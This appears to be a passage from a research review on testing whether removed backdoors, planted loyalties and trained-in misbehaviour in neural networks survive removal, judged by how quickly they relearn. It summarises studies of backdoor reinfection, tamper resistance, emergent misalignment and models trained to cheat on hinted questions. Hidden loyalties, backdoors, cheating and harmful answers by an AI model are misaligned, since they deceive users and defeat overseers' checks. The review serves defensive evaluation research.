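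Removal data for a loyalty could easily have the same weakness, for example if every prompt asks for an opinion of the politician and every answer opens by saying that views differ. The model might then learn to avoid that kind of exchange while keeping its favouritism. A tester could check by fine-tuning the model on even-handed conversations of the same form about unrelated people. If the loyalty to the politician returned, those conversations could not have taught it.

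Bouton's account of extinction in animal learning suggested that a model might recover faster if the relearning examples looked unlike the removal data, because they would lack cues associated with the removal. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, however, examples that resembled the removal data worked best. Both effects may exist, since dissimilar examples could avoid a block created by the removal, while similar ones could undo it. A tester who uses only one style of example could therefore miss a surviving loyalty.

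Harmless data are still less effective for relearning than the forgotten examples. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared relearning sets on unlearned models and found that indirect substitutes recovered far less than the original examples did. The choice of training algorithm mattered even more than the learning rate, and three of the five settings tried recovered too little to serve as a test.

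Yoon and colleagues also compared unlearning with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse, and found safety training far easier to reverse with examples of the same form. Teaching a formerly loyal model to give even-handed answers resembles safety training more than unlearning, because it replaces one reply with another without targeting whatever produced the first, so the loyalty might return quickly.

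### When a step count is too coarse

An experiment with a planted secret shows how a relearning test can give a dramatic result yet provide little evidence. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a transformer with about 810,000 weights until it always completed a certain opening with a secret string. They then suppressed the secret by editing different parts of the network. For each edited model, they counted how many steps of direct training on the secret it took to raise the secret's probability above 90%.

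The edited models took between one and three steps, and the unedited model, which had never lost the secret, took two. The step count therefore cannot distinguish a model that knows the secret from one that has lost it, so it cannot measure how much of the secret was left. Rupa and Andy nevertheless read the edited models' low counts as strong evidence that the secret had survived. They also do not report a count for a model that had never learned it, so the secret may have been easy to teach.

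A second test used indirect relearning, with 50 training steps on background text that did not contain the secret. The edited model never gave the secret a probability above 0.26%, and a network with random weights, which could not have contained it, stayed below 1.6%. The secret therefore returned almost at once in the first test but not at all in the second. The edited model did not clearly differ in either test from a comparison model already known to contain or lack the secret.

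Rupa and Andy offer a separate reason to think something survived. A linear probe could still pick out the secret perfectly from the edited model's internal states. They acknowledge that the probe's task was easy, since each of these small models held only one secret.

A relearning test on a loyalty could fail in the same way if it used a high learning rate or very explicit examples, because every model would then become loyal within a few steps. The tester can lower the learning rate until the never-loyal control needs hundreds of steps, so that a formerly loyal model has room to be faster. The tester can also measure something finer than a count, as Zhou did by tracking the probability of the right answer after each update.

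### Training a model to relearn slowly

Companies that publish a model's weights have a practical interest in relearning speed, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them. Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning that a model withstands before a removed or blocked behaviour returns. Developers try to increase it by simulating the person who will do the fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes one approach as a contest between two sides. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve:

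$$\min_\theta \Big[\, \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{removal}}(\theta + \delta) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) \Big]$$

$L_{\text{removal}}$ is low when the unwanted knowledge stays out of the model's answers, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low when its other abilities are intact. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ to the weights, up to size $\rho$, and picks the one that restores the most unwanted knowledge. The developer wants weights for which even that change restores little. A small, well-chosen change to the weights is often enough to undo ordinary unlearning.

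In TAR, a better-known method from Tamirisa and colleagues, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model's original weights so that the attacks achieve less.

Both methods reward a model for relearning slowly, and neither requires the knowledge to be gone. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two ways of unlearning hazardous biology in a 7-billion-weight model. After ordinary unlearning, fine-tuning on 60 examples brought the model to 63% accuracy. When the unlearning included an added term that makes later fine-tuning less effective, the same examples brought it to only 36%. A tester who judged by recovery alone would conclude that the second model had lost much more of the knowledge, even though its developers had specifically trained it to do well on such a test. Slow recovery can be trained in, so it does not by itself prove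 that anything has been erased. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can also make a deliberately planted fault resistant to later training.

Tamper resistance that developers report often fails when other people test it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, cite a review which found that papers on tamper-resistance defences often claim to withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result under outside testing was several hundred. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that reported durability depends on the settings of the attack. Deeb and Roger got a similar result with RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got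 from fine-tuning the original model.

*TamperBench* makes this kind of search a routine part of testing. Hossain and colleagues used nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. They scored answers to harmful requests for harmfulness from 0 to 1, where 1 is a full and convincing answer. Every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

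One of their comparisons shows how much the settings matter. They applied a defence called Booster to Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned it for at most 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. The defended model scored 0.07 and an undefended one scored 0.56, which would suggest that the defence had nearly solved the problem. But under full-strength fine-tuning, the defended model scored at least 0.82, which would suggest that the defence had done almost nothing.

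These defences protect refusals, which are trained dispositions, so the benchmark is closer to the case of loyalty than tests on biology facts are. But Hossain and colleagues measured how easily fine-tuning removes a disposition to refuse, while a relearning test on a formerly loyal model measures how easily a removed disposition returns. The two would be similar only if the model's even-handed answers were hiding an intact loyalty, as refusals hide an intact ability to help.

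A model can also relearn slowly because unlearning has damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran the same relearning attack on eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the models that had changed mainly on the unwanted subject regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Others regained little, but only because their general behaviour had collapsed. Testing how well the formerly loyal model learns an unrelated behaviour would expose this kind of damage and might also expose some kinds of tamper resistance. The test would miss a defence aimed only at the principal, because the model would learn everything else at the normal speed.

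### Models that never saw the data

Developers can avoid the need for unlearning by filtering unwanted text out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* and reported that the resulting models resist fine-tuning on the missing knowledge. A filtered model is a useful comparison in a relearning test because it shows how fast a model learns knowledge that is missing rather than suppressed. It is a large-scale version of the never-trained control, although it may still learn much of the background from the remaining text.

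Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of these models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Each model has 6.9 billion weights, and one was trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The researchers could change how fast either model learned without changing its outputs.

Their method uses a peculiarity of transformers. To decide which earlier words matter for the next one, a transformer multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys. If someone multiplies all the query weights by 8 and divides all the key weights by 8, every product stays the same, and so does every output. But the model now responds differently to training. Suppose that one query weight $q$ and one key weight $k$ affect the loss only through their product $p = qk$, and let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to $p$. A gradient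 step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $q$ by $-\eta g k$ and $k$ by $-\eta g q$, so the product changes by approximately:

$$\Delta p \approx k\,\Delta q + q\,\Delta k = -\eta\, g\,(q^2 + k^2)$$

If $q = 3$ and $k = 1/3$, the product is 1 and the sum of squares is about 9.1. If both are 1, the product is still 1, so the model gives the same answers before any training, but the sum of squares is only 2, so the first training step has less than a quarter of the effect. If $q = 9$ and $k = 1/9$, the answers are again the same, but the first step has about nine times the effect it has when $q = 3$.

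Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned both models on hazardous biology questions for 293 steps, with three runs in each condition.

| Model | Weights | Steps to 60% accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | original | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | original | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
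| Unfiltered | rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With their original weights, the unfiltered model learned faster than the filtered one, as expected if it already had some of the knowledge. Rescaling the filtered model closed the gap on the training questions, and rescaling the unfiltered model made it the slower of the two. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance. Their results don't fully support this, because they compared a filtered model rescaled for speed with an unmodified unfiltered model. The filtered model also remained six points behind on questions outside the training set, although with three runs this could be chance. Still, the experiment shows that a difference in learning speed can have causes other than what the models know.

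Their experiment on a much smaller model, BERT-Tiny, bears more directly on savings. They trained it on a task, then unlearned the task until its accuracy was close to guessing. The model needed 252 steps on average to relearn the task. A copy that had never learned it needed only 75, so the savings were about −2.4, and a tester might have concluded that unlearning had worked extremely well. In one run, they rescaled the unlearned model's query and key weights. Relearning took 280 steps before the change and 25 after. Against the same control, savings rose from about −2.7 to 0.67, while the model's outputs and the information in its internal states stayed exactly the same.

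This was a single run, and the control was not perfectly matched because it did worse on the tasks that unlearning was supposed to preserve. Even so, whether the savings were positive or negative depended on something unrelated to what the model had retained.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that removal as Deeb and Roger define it, in terms of mutual information, does not guarantee slow relearning. Suppose a model predicts $a \times x$, where $x$ is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is always $x$. If $a = 0$, the model always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The squared loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, which has a slope of −1 at $a = 0$, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1 and makes every answer right. The model already had the input it needed and only had to start using it. Similarly, a model that knows all about a politician and can write persuasively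 may already have most of what it needs to act loyally toward that politician.

The timing of the original training can also affect relearning speed. Rosati and colleagues gave a language model with 160 million weights a fixed amount of training on a task, but varied where that training fell in a longer sequence of other training. The model tended to recover the task faster when the training on it came later. A loyalty that an insider added near the end of a training run might therefore return faster than one added earlier with the same data, even if the developer later applied the same removal to both.

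The effect of rescaling is exact only for plain gradient descent. Other training algorithms respond differently, and trying several learning rates may cancel some of the effect, though the large difference in the BERT experiment remained after such a search. Comparing models at one fixed setting is therefore risky. It is safer to look for the fastest recovery of the formerly loyal model and of each control separately, including versions with rescaled weights, and then compare those speeds.

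## Backdoors removed from image classifiers

Researchers who study backdoors in image classifiers plant the backdoor themselves, so they can fairly easily make a well-matched control by training the same network without it.

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label, such as "dog" or "ship". To plant a backdoor, an attacker typically adds a small mark, called the trigger, to some of the training pictures and labels them all "aeroplane". The trained classifier still labels ordinary pictures correctly, but it labels pictures that have the trigger as "aeroplane". The attack success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger that get this label. Researchers have usually judged a removal method by whether it brings this rate close to zero without making the classifier worse at labelling ordinary pictures.

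### Reinfection after defence

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, appear to have been the first to use relearning speed to check whether a backdoor had been removed. They knew of no earlier work that measured whether a backdoor was easier to put back after removal. They removed backdoors with several methods, then repeated the original attack on each cleaned classifier and on one that had never had a backdoor. They counted training in epochs, complete passes through the training data.

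When 10% of the training images carried the trigger, a classifier cleaned by fine-tuning returned to a 93.5% success rate within two epochs. The never-backdoored classifier took seven epochs to reach a similar rate, so the savings were 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. When 1% of the images carried the trigger, the never-backdoored classifier took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%. The cleaned classifiers passed that rate in three to six epochs, so the savings were roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

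Almost every removal method left the classifier easier to reinfect, but by widely varying amounts. With one poisoned picture in a thousand, three epochs of training brought the backdoor's success rate to 2.3% after super-fine-tuning, Sha and colleagues' own method, and to 76.3% after another method. Super-fine-tuning repeatedly raises the learning rate to a high value to make the classifier forget the trigger, then lowers it to protect ordinary accuracy. This fits the results from artificial languages, where a low learning rate could stop a behaviour while leaving more of the old structure in place.

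The 76.3% figure, which came after a method called anti-backdoor learning, may not reflect relearning. Elsewhere, the same study reports that anti-backdoor learning left a backdoor of this type with a success rate of 89.6%, so the classifier may never have lost the backdoor.

### Retuning with a handful of poisoned pictures

In Sha and colleagues' test, the never-backdoored classifier also learned the backdoor, only more slowly. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used so few poisoned pictures that a never-backdoored classifier learned almost nothing from them. In their main experiments, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and put a trigger in 5% of them. They then removed the backdoor with five published methods:

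- ANP looks for the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances of the weights and deletes them.
- I-BAU and FT-SAM are two forms of fine-tuning on ordinary pictures, designed to make the result more robust.
- FST also fine-tunes on ordinary pictures, but restarts the final layer from random weights and pushes it away from its backdoored state.
- BTI reconstructs the trigger as well as it can, then trains the classifier to label pictures with the reconstructed trigger correctly.

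After removal, no success rate was above 6%. Min and colleagues then trained each cleaned classifier for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, one to ten of them poisoned, a step they call retuning. The original training had used about 2,500 poisoned pictures. The table gives the success rates after retuning, with the number of poisoned pictures in brackets. The hidden pattern differs from picture to picture, and in the clean-label attack the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels.

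| Classifier | Corner patch (5) | Faint noise (1) | Hidden pattern (10) | Clean-label attack (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Cleaned with ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| Cleaned with I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Cleaned with FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| Cleaned with FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| Cleaned with BTI | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
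| Cleaned with the true trigger | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Min and colleagues found that retraining with a single noisy picture among 1,000 was enough to restore more than half of the backdoor, whichever of the five methods had removed it. Across their experiments, recovery averaged about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, which had been two of the best methods available. They could also restore backdoors without retraining, by adding faint computed patterns to the marked pictures.

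There were exceptions. When 1% of the training pictures had carried the noise trigger, the classifier cleaned with ANP reached 0.8% after retuning, less than the never-backdoored classifier's 2.8%. When 5% and 10% had carried it, the backdoor returned to 55% and 77% after cleaning with ANP. That could mean a more heavily trained behaviour leaves more behind, but after cleaning with FST, the same backdoor returned to nearly 100% in all three cases.

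### Why the never-backdoored classifier matters

The first row of the table shows that five pictures of a corner patch are not enough to teach it to a classifier that was never backdoored. This comparison justifies the conclusion that something of the backdoor survived. Without the comparison, a return to 100% would prove very little, because any classifier might have learned the patch from five pictures.

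Min and colleagues used five pictures with the corner patch as their relearning set because, they report, ten would have considerably raised the success rate of the never-backdoored classifier too. A tester could calibrate a loyalty test the same way, by finding the largest relearning set that leaves a never-loyal control almost unchanged and giving that set to the formerly loyal model. This would avoid the problem in Rupa and Andy's experiment, where every model learned too quickly for the step count to distinguish them.

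One weakness is that neither this control nor the one in Sha and colleagues' study had gone through any of the removal methods. Deleting neurons or fine-tuning might make any classifier learn a trigger faster. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole result, since five rather different methods would all need to have the same large side effect.

Another possibility is that the backdoor was only partly removed. The success rate could miss this because it counts only the classifier's final label. If the trigger still raised the probability of "aeroplane" from almost nothing to 40%, and "dog" stood at 50%, the success rate would be zero, but a little retraining could make "aeroplane" the more probable label.

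### Removal with the known trigger

The last row of the table shows what Min and colleagues call exact purification, the only removal method in these tests that used the true trigger. They added the trigger to a tenth of the pictures used for removal, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the classifier for 20 epochs. After retuning, the success rate stayed about as low as in the never-backdoored classifier. A real defender usually cannot use this method because they don't know the trigger.

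Min and colleagues take this as evidence of a more thorough removal. On this view, showing the classifier the true trigger with correct labels breaks the connection between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the classifier has to relearn it from scratch during retuning.

Another possible explanation, which is less reassuring, is that the classifier learned to ignore that particular mark because it was trained on many pictures in which the mark had no bearing on the correct label. One to ten contrary examples might be too few to reverse this, even if much of the original backdoor were still in the weights.

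A classifier trained to ignore the mark should learn the backdoor more slowly than one that never had it, whereas a classifier that has merely lost the backdoor should learn it at about the same speed. This difference would appear only if the never-backdoored classifier were also learning, but the relearning sets were so small that both classifiers stayed near zero. The remaining differences are inconsistent. The noise trigger rose by about 7 percentage points in the never-backdoored classifier and by less than 2 after exact purification, as one would expect if the purified classifier had learned to ignore it. For the hidden pattern, however, the purified classifier ended slightly higher. These data cannot distinguish the two explanations, but a second round of retuning might, if it included enough poisoned pictures for the never-backdoored classifier to learn from.

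BTI also trains the classifier to give correct labels despite a trigger, but it uses a reconstruction of the trigger instead of the real one. The backdoor returned at rates between 69% and 100%. Training with an approximate trigger therefore stopped the behaviour but did not prevent its quick return. Someone removing a loyalty will usually have to rely on an approximation too, because even if they know who the principal is, they have to guess at the situations in which the model would favour that principal.

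### Distance from the backdoored model

To explain why exact purification held and the other methods failed, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored classifier with those of each cleaned one:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{cleaned}}$$

The mixture is the backdoored classifier at $t = 0$ and the cleaned one at $t = 1$. A weight that is 0.8 in the backdoored classifier and 0.2 in the cleaned one is 0.5 halfway between them. Two networks show linear mode connectivity if every mixture on the line between them works about as well as they do. If performance collapses somewhere along the line, there is a barrier, and researchers say the networks lie in different basins, like two valleys with a ridge between them.

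On ordinary pictures, there was almost no barrier between the backdoored and cleaned classifiers. On marked pictures, the backdoor's success rate is high at the backdoored end of the line and low at the cleaned end, so what matters is where it falls. After the five ordinary cleaning methods, the backdoor worked on more than 20% of marked pictures when the mixture was a little over half backdoored. After exact purification, it worked on no more than 2% at that point, and it stayed almost inactive until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored.

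Min and colleagues conclude that the ordinary methods stop too early. These methods reach the nearest weights at which the trigger fails, which are still so close to the backdoored ones that a few steps of retuning can restore the backdoor. Exact purification moves the classifier much further from the backdoored weights along this line.

Distance cannot be the whole explanation. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) introduced FST, a method designed to move a classifier away from its backdoored state. It adds a penalty that grows the more the final layer's new weights point in the same direction as the old ones. Yet the backdoor returned after FST about as readily as after the other methods, perhaps because enough of it remained in the earlier layers. The rescaling experiments by Rosati and colleagues also changed a model's weights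 a great deal without changing any of its outputs. If distance matters, it must be measured in directions that affect the backdoor.

Min and colleagues built their own removal method, path-aware minimization, around the idea of distance. At each training step, they move temporarily from the current weights $W$ towards the backdoored weights $W_0$, work out there how to make the backdoor fail, and apply that correction to the current weights:

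$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert}\right)$$

The loss $L$ is low when the classifier gives correct labels to both ordinary pictures and pictures with a reconstructed trigger. $\rho$ sets how far back to step. The backdoor is more active at the temporary point, so the correction is larger than at the current weights, and training continues after the trigger first fails.

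This method relies on the same kind of reconstructed trigger as BTI, but after retuning, the four backdoors had success rates of only 3 to 8%. With the noise trigger, larger steps reduced recovery, and the success rate after retuning fell from 33% at $\rho = 0.1$ to 10% at $\rho = 0.3$ and 3% at $\rho = 0.5$. Accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped by about two percentage points, and the backdoor's success rate still returned to about 14% in some other experiments.

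These results support the idea that position along the line affects how easily a backdoor returns. They do not show that the backdoor is gone, because the method is a form of trained tamper resistance, in which the classifier is trained to keep the backdoor inactive after its weights are moved back towards their old values.

### Looking for the backdoor inside the network

Someone who has the weights can also look for traces without any retraining. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, identify the neurons in a backdoored classifier that respond most to the trigger. They then measure how similarly these neurons behave on marked pictures in the backdoored classifier and in the cleaned one. To put the result on a scale, they make the same comparison with a never-backdoored classifier. For one layer, with $S$ for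 similarity to the backdoored classifier, the score is:

$$\frac{S_{\text{cleaned}} - S_{\text{never}}}{1 - S_{\text{never}}}$$

If the cleaned classifier has a similarity of 0.9 to the backdoored one and the never-backdoored classifier has 0.4, the score is (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. A score of 0 means the cleaned classifier is no more similar to the backdoored one than a classifier without the backdoor is, and 1 means it is identical to the backdoored one. Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores over all layers and found that the average stayed high after several removal methods, even when the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero.

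This agrees with the retuning results, but a cleaned classifier could also score high without any of the backdoor remaining. It starts from the backdoored classifier's weights, so the two probably resemble each other in many ways unrelated to the trigger. The never-backdoored classifier was trained separately, and its neurons may serve different functions. A fairer zero point would be a classifier that shared most of its training history with the backdoored one and differed only in the poisoned pictures.

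### Models that write text

In 2024, Min and colleagues named language models as a next step. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on models that write about pictures. The backdoors made a model write "you have been hacked lol" whenever a picture contained a trigger.

Yang and colleagues' removal method needs the weights from before the backdoor was planted. They calculate how the suspect fine-tuning changed those weights, then fine-tune the original model for a few steps on 64 harmless examples and calculate that change too. The two changes mostly point in the same directions. The method subtracts from the suspect model the few directions that have no close counterpart in the harmless change. In their main experiments, this reduced the success rate of all six backdoors they tried to zero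 without further training the suspect model.

Yang and colleagues then retrained cleaned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. The backdoor returned to a high success rate with as few as 50 examples in models cleaned by two older pruning-based methods, but it returned much more slowly in models cleaned by their own method. They conclude that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch after their method is used.

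That conclusion requires a comparison with a model that never had the backdoor, which they did not include, so the slow curve could match the speed of first learning or still be several times faster. One of the two pruning methods was also a poor comparison, because the backdoors still worked on 50 to 60% of marked pictures before retraining began. The other had reduced that rate to below 4%, so its fast recovery is better evidence of suppression.

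The backdoor in this experiment was in a small adapter that converts pictures into a form the language model can process. The language model itself did not change. Yang and colleagues also removed backdoors planted by fine-tuning the whole model, but their relearning test covered only the adapter.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 115 experiments on language models that act as agents. The defender plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to displace an unknown one, and then trains the harmless backdoor away. Planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training it away removed almost all the rest. The experiments also showed that recognising a trigger is separable from acting on it, so an agent could still recognise a trigger it no longer acts on. A relearning test might detect this remaining recognition when the backdoor's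 success rate does not.

### From a fixed trigger to a loyalty

A backdoor of this kind is a single link from a mark to a label or phrase. When it returns, there is little doubt that it is the same behaviour, because the classifier can show it in only one way. The return of a loyalty is harder to recognise because it can be partial.

The difference in relearning speed between the tested model and its control will probably be smaller for a loyalty than for an image backdoor. A handful of examples teaches a classifier that never had a backdoor almost nothing, because it has no existing association between a corner patch and aeroplanes. But a language model that was never loyal already has most of the capabilities required for simple favouritism, so any relearning set large enough to revive an old loyalty may also be large enough to create a new one. A more specific target would help, such as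 a loyalty that appears only under the original narrow condition.

Some of the classifier experiments address Deeb and Roger's suspicion that later training easily reverses what fine-tuning added. For CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, Min and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning networks that had already learned to classify other pictures. After removal with three of the five methods, training on 10 to 35 poisoned pictures brought those backdoors back to between 46% and 100%, while a network that never had a backdoor stayed below 2%. A behaviour added late in training can therefore survive removal well enough to return quickly, at least when it is as simple as giving marked pictures a particular label.

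## Misbehaviour trained out of language models

Loyalty is a disposition that shows in how a model treats people and topics across many conversations. The closest evidence on removed loyalties therefore comes from experiments that plant bad dispositions in language models, train them out and then try to bring them back.

### Two planted faults

In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with about 20 billion weights. They gave one copy a narrow fault and another a broad one.

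The narrow fault is cheating. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most of them with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that an MIT researcher had answered E. The training answers started with normal reasoning, then brought up the hint and gave the option it pointed to. To measure cheating, the researchers asked 200 new questions with and without a hint. When the original model got a question right without the hint, adding the hint made it switch to the wrong option 26.1% of the time. After fine-tuning, the figure was 70.3%.

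The broad fault is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned only on code with security holes starts to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, when a user said they were bored, the model suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs. Another language model scored 800 of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight open-ended questions, and 29.5% counted as misaligned, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

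Cheating resembles a loyalty that appears only under a known condition, like the loyalties Lamerton and Roger trained. Emergent misalignment is more like a loyalty with no trigger, and in both cases a developer cannot write training examples aimed at the trigger. He et al. used 1,000 hinted questions with honest answers to remove the cheating, but only 500 general safety questions to remove the misalignment.

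### Four removal methods

The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, gradient ascent (which raises the loss on the bad answers), ordinary reinforcement learning and a method of their own called PEARL. The reinforcement learning method has the model answer each prompt several times and scores every answer. It then compares each score $r$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

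$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of four answers is honest and scores 1 while the others score −1, $A$ is about 1.73 for the honest answer and −0.58 for the others. If all four are honest, their scores are equal, so $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This often happens with a partly reformed model, which rarely begins a bad answer and so gets little practice at recovering from one.

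In PEARL, the researchers collect bad answers from the model before removal, cut them off at random points and have the model continue from there. They score only the continuation, so the model learns to return to a good answer after a bad start. They chose this design because earlier work had found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply.

The next table shows how often the models cheated after removal, and again after He and colleagues fine-tuned them on 6,000 unrelated examples of reasoning about mathematics and code.

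| Removal method | GPT-OSS-20B, after removal | GPT-OSS-20B, after unrelated training | Qwen3-4B, after removal | Qwen3-4B, after unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% | 11.5% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.3% | 12.7% | 79.1% | 4.9% |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

These figures come from single runs. The revised version, *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), repeats the removal with three random seeds. On GPT-OSS-20B it gets 5.9% for supervised fine-tuning and 2.0% for PEARL, so the ranking straight after removal seems reliable. The rise after unrelated training is less certain, because PEARL's 1.7% amounts to two questions and its 3.8% to about four.

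Gradient ascent was the least useful method. It left GPT-OSS-20B cheating 46.1% of the time. On the smaller Qwen3-4B it cut cheating to 0.3%, but the model stopped working, answering only 0.3% of the hinted questions correctly.

The reasoning examples may have raised the rate from 6.0% to 11.5% by making the treated model more susceptible to hints in general, as the original model had been, rather than by restoring the planted fault. Without any training to cheat, the original model fell for 26.1% of the hints, more than twice the treated model's rate after the unrelated training. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to give the same 6,000 examples to a model that had never learned to cheat but had gone through the same removal.

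In the misaligned model, the unrelated examples had the opposite effect. Supervised fine-tuning had cut its misalignment to 3.6%, and the unrelated examples reduced it further, to 0.9%. Fine-tuning a formerly loyal model on neutral text could likewise make it more or less loyal, depending on how the original model behaves.

### Relearning compared with first learning

He and colleagues also retrained the treated models on the data that had caused each fault, which comes much closer to a relearning test. For emergent misalignment, they gave the original GPT-OSS-20B the same training, so the results show how quickly a model first learns the fault. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after training on increasing amounts of insecure code.

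| Model | 0 examples | 500 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 2.5% | 16.3% | 20.0% | 27.0% | 29.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on safety answers | 3.6% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on secure code | 5.3% | 8.3% | 14.6% | 21.5% | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 5.0% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 12.6% | 16.9% |
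| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.8% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PEARL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

He and colleagues use these curves to rank the removal methods by durability, and PEARL is clearly the most durable. Whether any of the fault remained is a separate question, which requires comparing each treated model with the original.

After 500 examples, the model treated with safety answers showed 9.6% misalignment, against 2.5% for the original. By 2,000 examples it was less misaligned than the original, and it remained so. Its savings therefore depend on the target level of misalignment. Linear interpolation between the measured points shows the treated model first reaching 9% after about 450 examples and the original after about 1,210, so the savings are roughly 0.6. For a target of 15%, the treated model needs about 5,050 examples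 and the original about 1,860, so the savings are −1.7. A tester who chose the target after seeing the curves could have reported either result.

The early lead is some evidence that part of the fault survived, especially since the models treated with secure code and gradient ascent had the lead too. But all three models started above the original's 1.5%, so the fault may just not have been fully removed. He and colleagues also used batches of 128, so 500 examples come to only about four gradient steps, and in a single run chance could account for much of the lead.

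The later lag is probably due to the choice of control. The original model was not trained on the 500 safety answers, and that training may have made the treated model harder to misalign. The original model fine-tuned on those answers would be a closer equivalent of the never-loyal control.

PEARL's result is the most impressive here, but it cannot show that PEARL erased the fault. The PEARL model stayed near zero on the same data that brought the original model to 29.5%, so PEARL must have added tamper resistance, whether or not it also removed the fault.

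He and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B and found the same order of methods, with every treated model far below the original. However, their first measurement came after 12,000 examples, when any early lead would have ended. On GPT-OSS-20B, the order mostly stayed the same across a twentyfold range of learning rates.

For the cheating fault, PEARL again relearned most slowly on GPT-OSS-20B. On Qwen3-4B, the model trained with PEARL cheated less straight after removal, but the model given supervised fine-tuning cheated less once both were retrained on larger numbers of cheating examples. He and colleagues attribute this to the fault's narrow trigger, which training on honest answers to hinted questions targets directly. An owner who knows exactly when a model favours its former principal might therefore do as well with simple fine-tuning. The Qwen3-4B result also means that the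 cheating rate straight after removal does not predict how durable the removal will be.

### Different speeds from the same starting rate

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) give a mathematical account of how earlier training whose effects are no longer visible can still speed up later training. They write about aligning a model, but they define alignment as any chosen set of replies, so their equations can also describe loyal replies.

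Let $s$ be the probability that the model gives a loyal reply. Let $a_i$ be the chance that a loyal reply continues with token $i$, $b_i$ the same chance for any other reply, and $p_i$ the share of the relearning set that continues with that token. In a simplified case where loyal and other replies have no tokens in common, a gradient step changes $s$ in proportion to:

$$s(1-s)\Big[\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i \;-\; s\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; (1-s)\sum_i b_i^2\Big]$$

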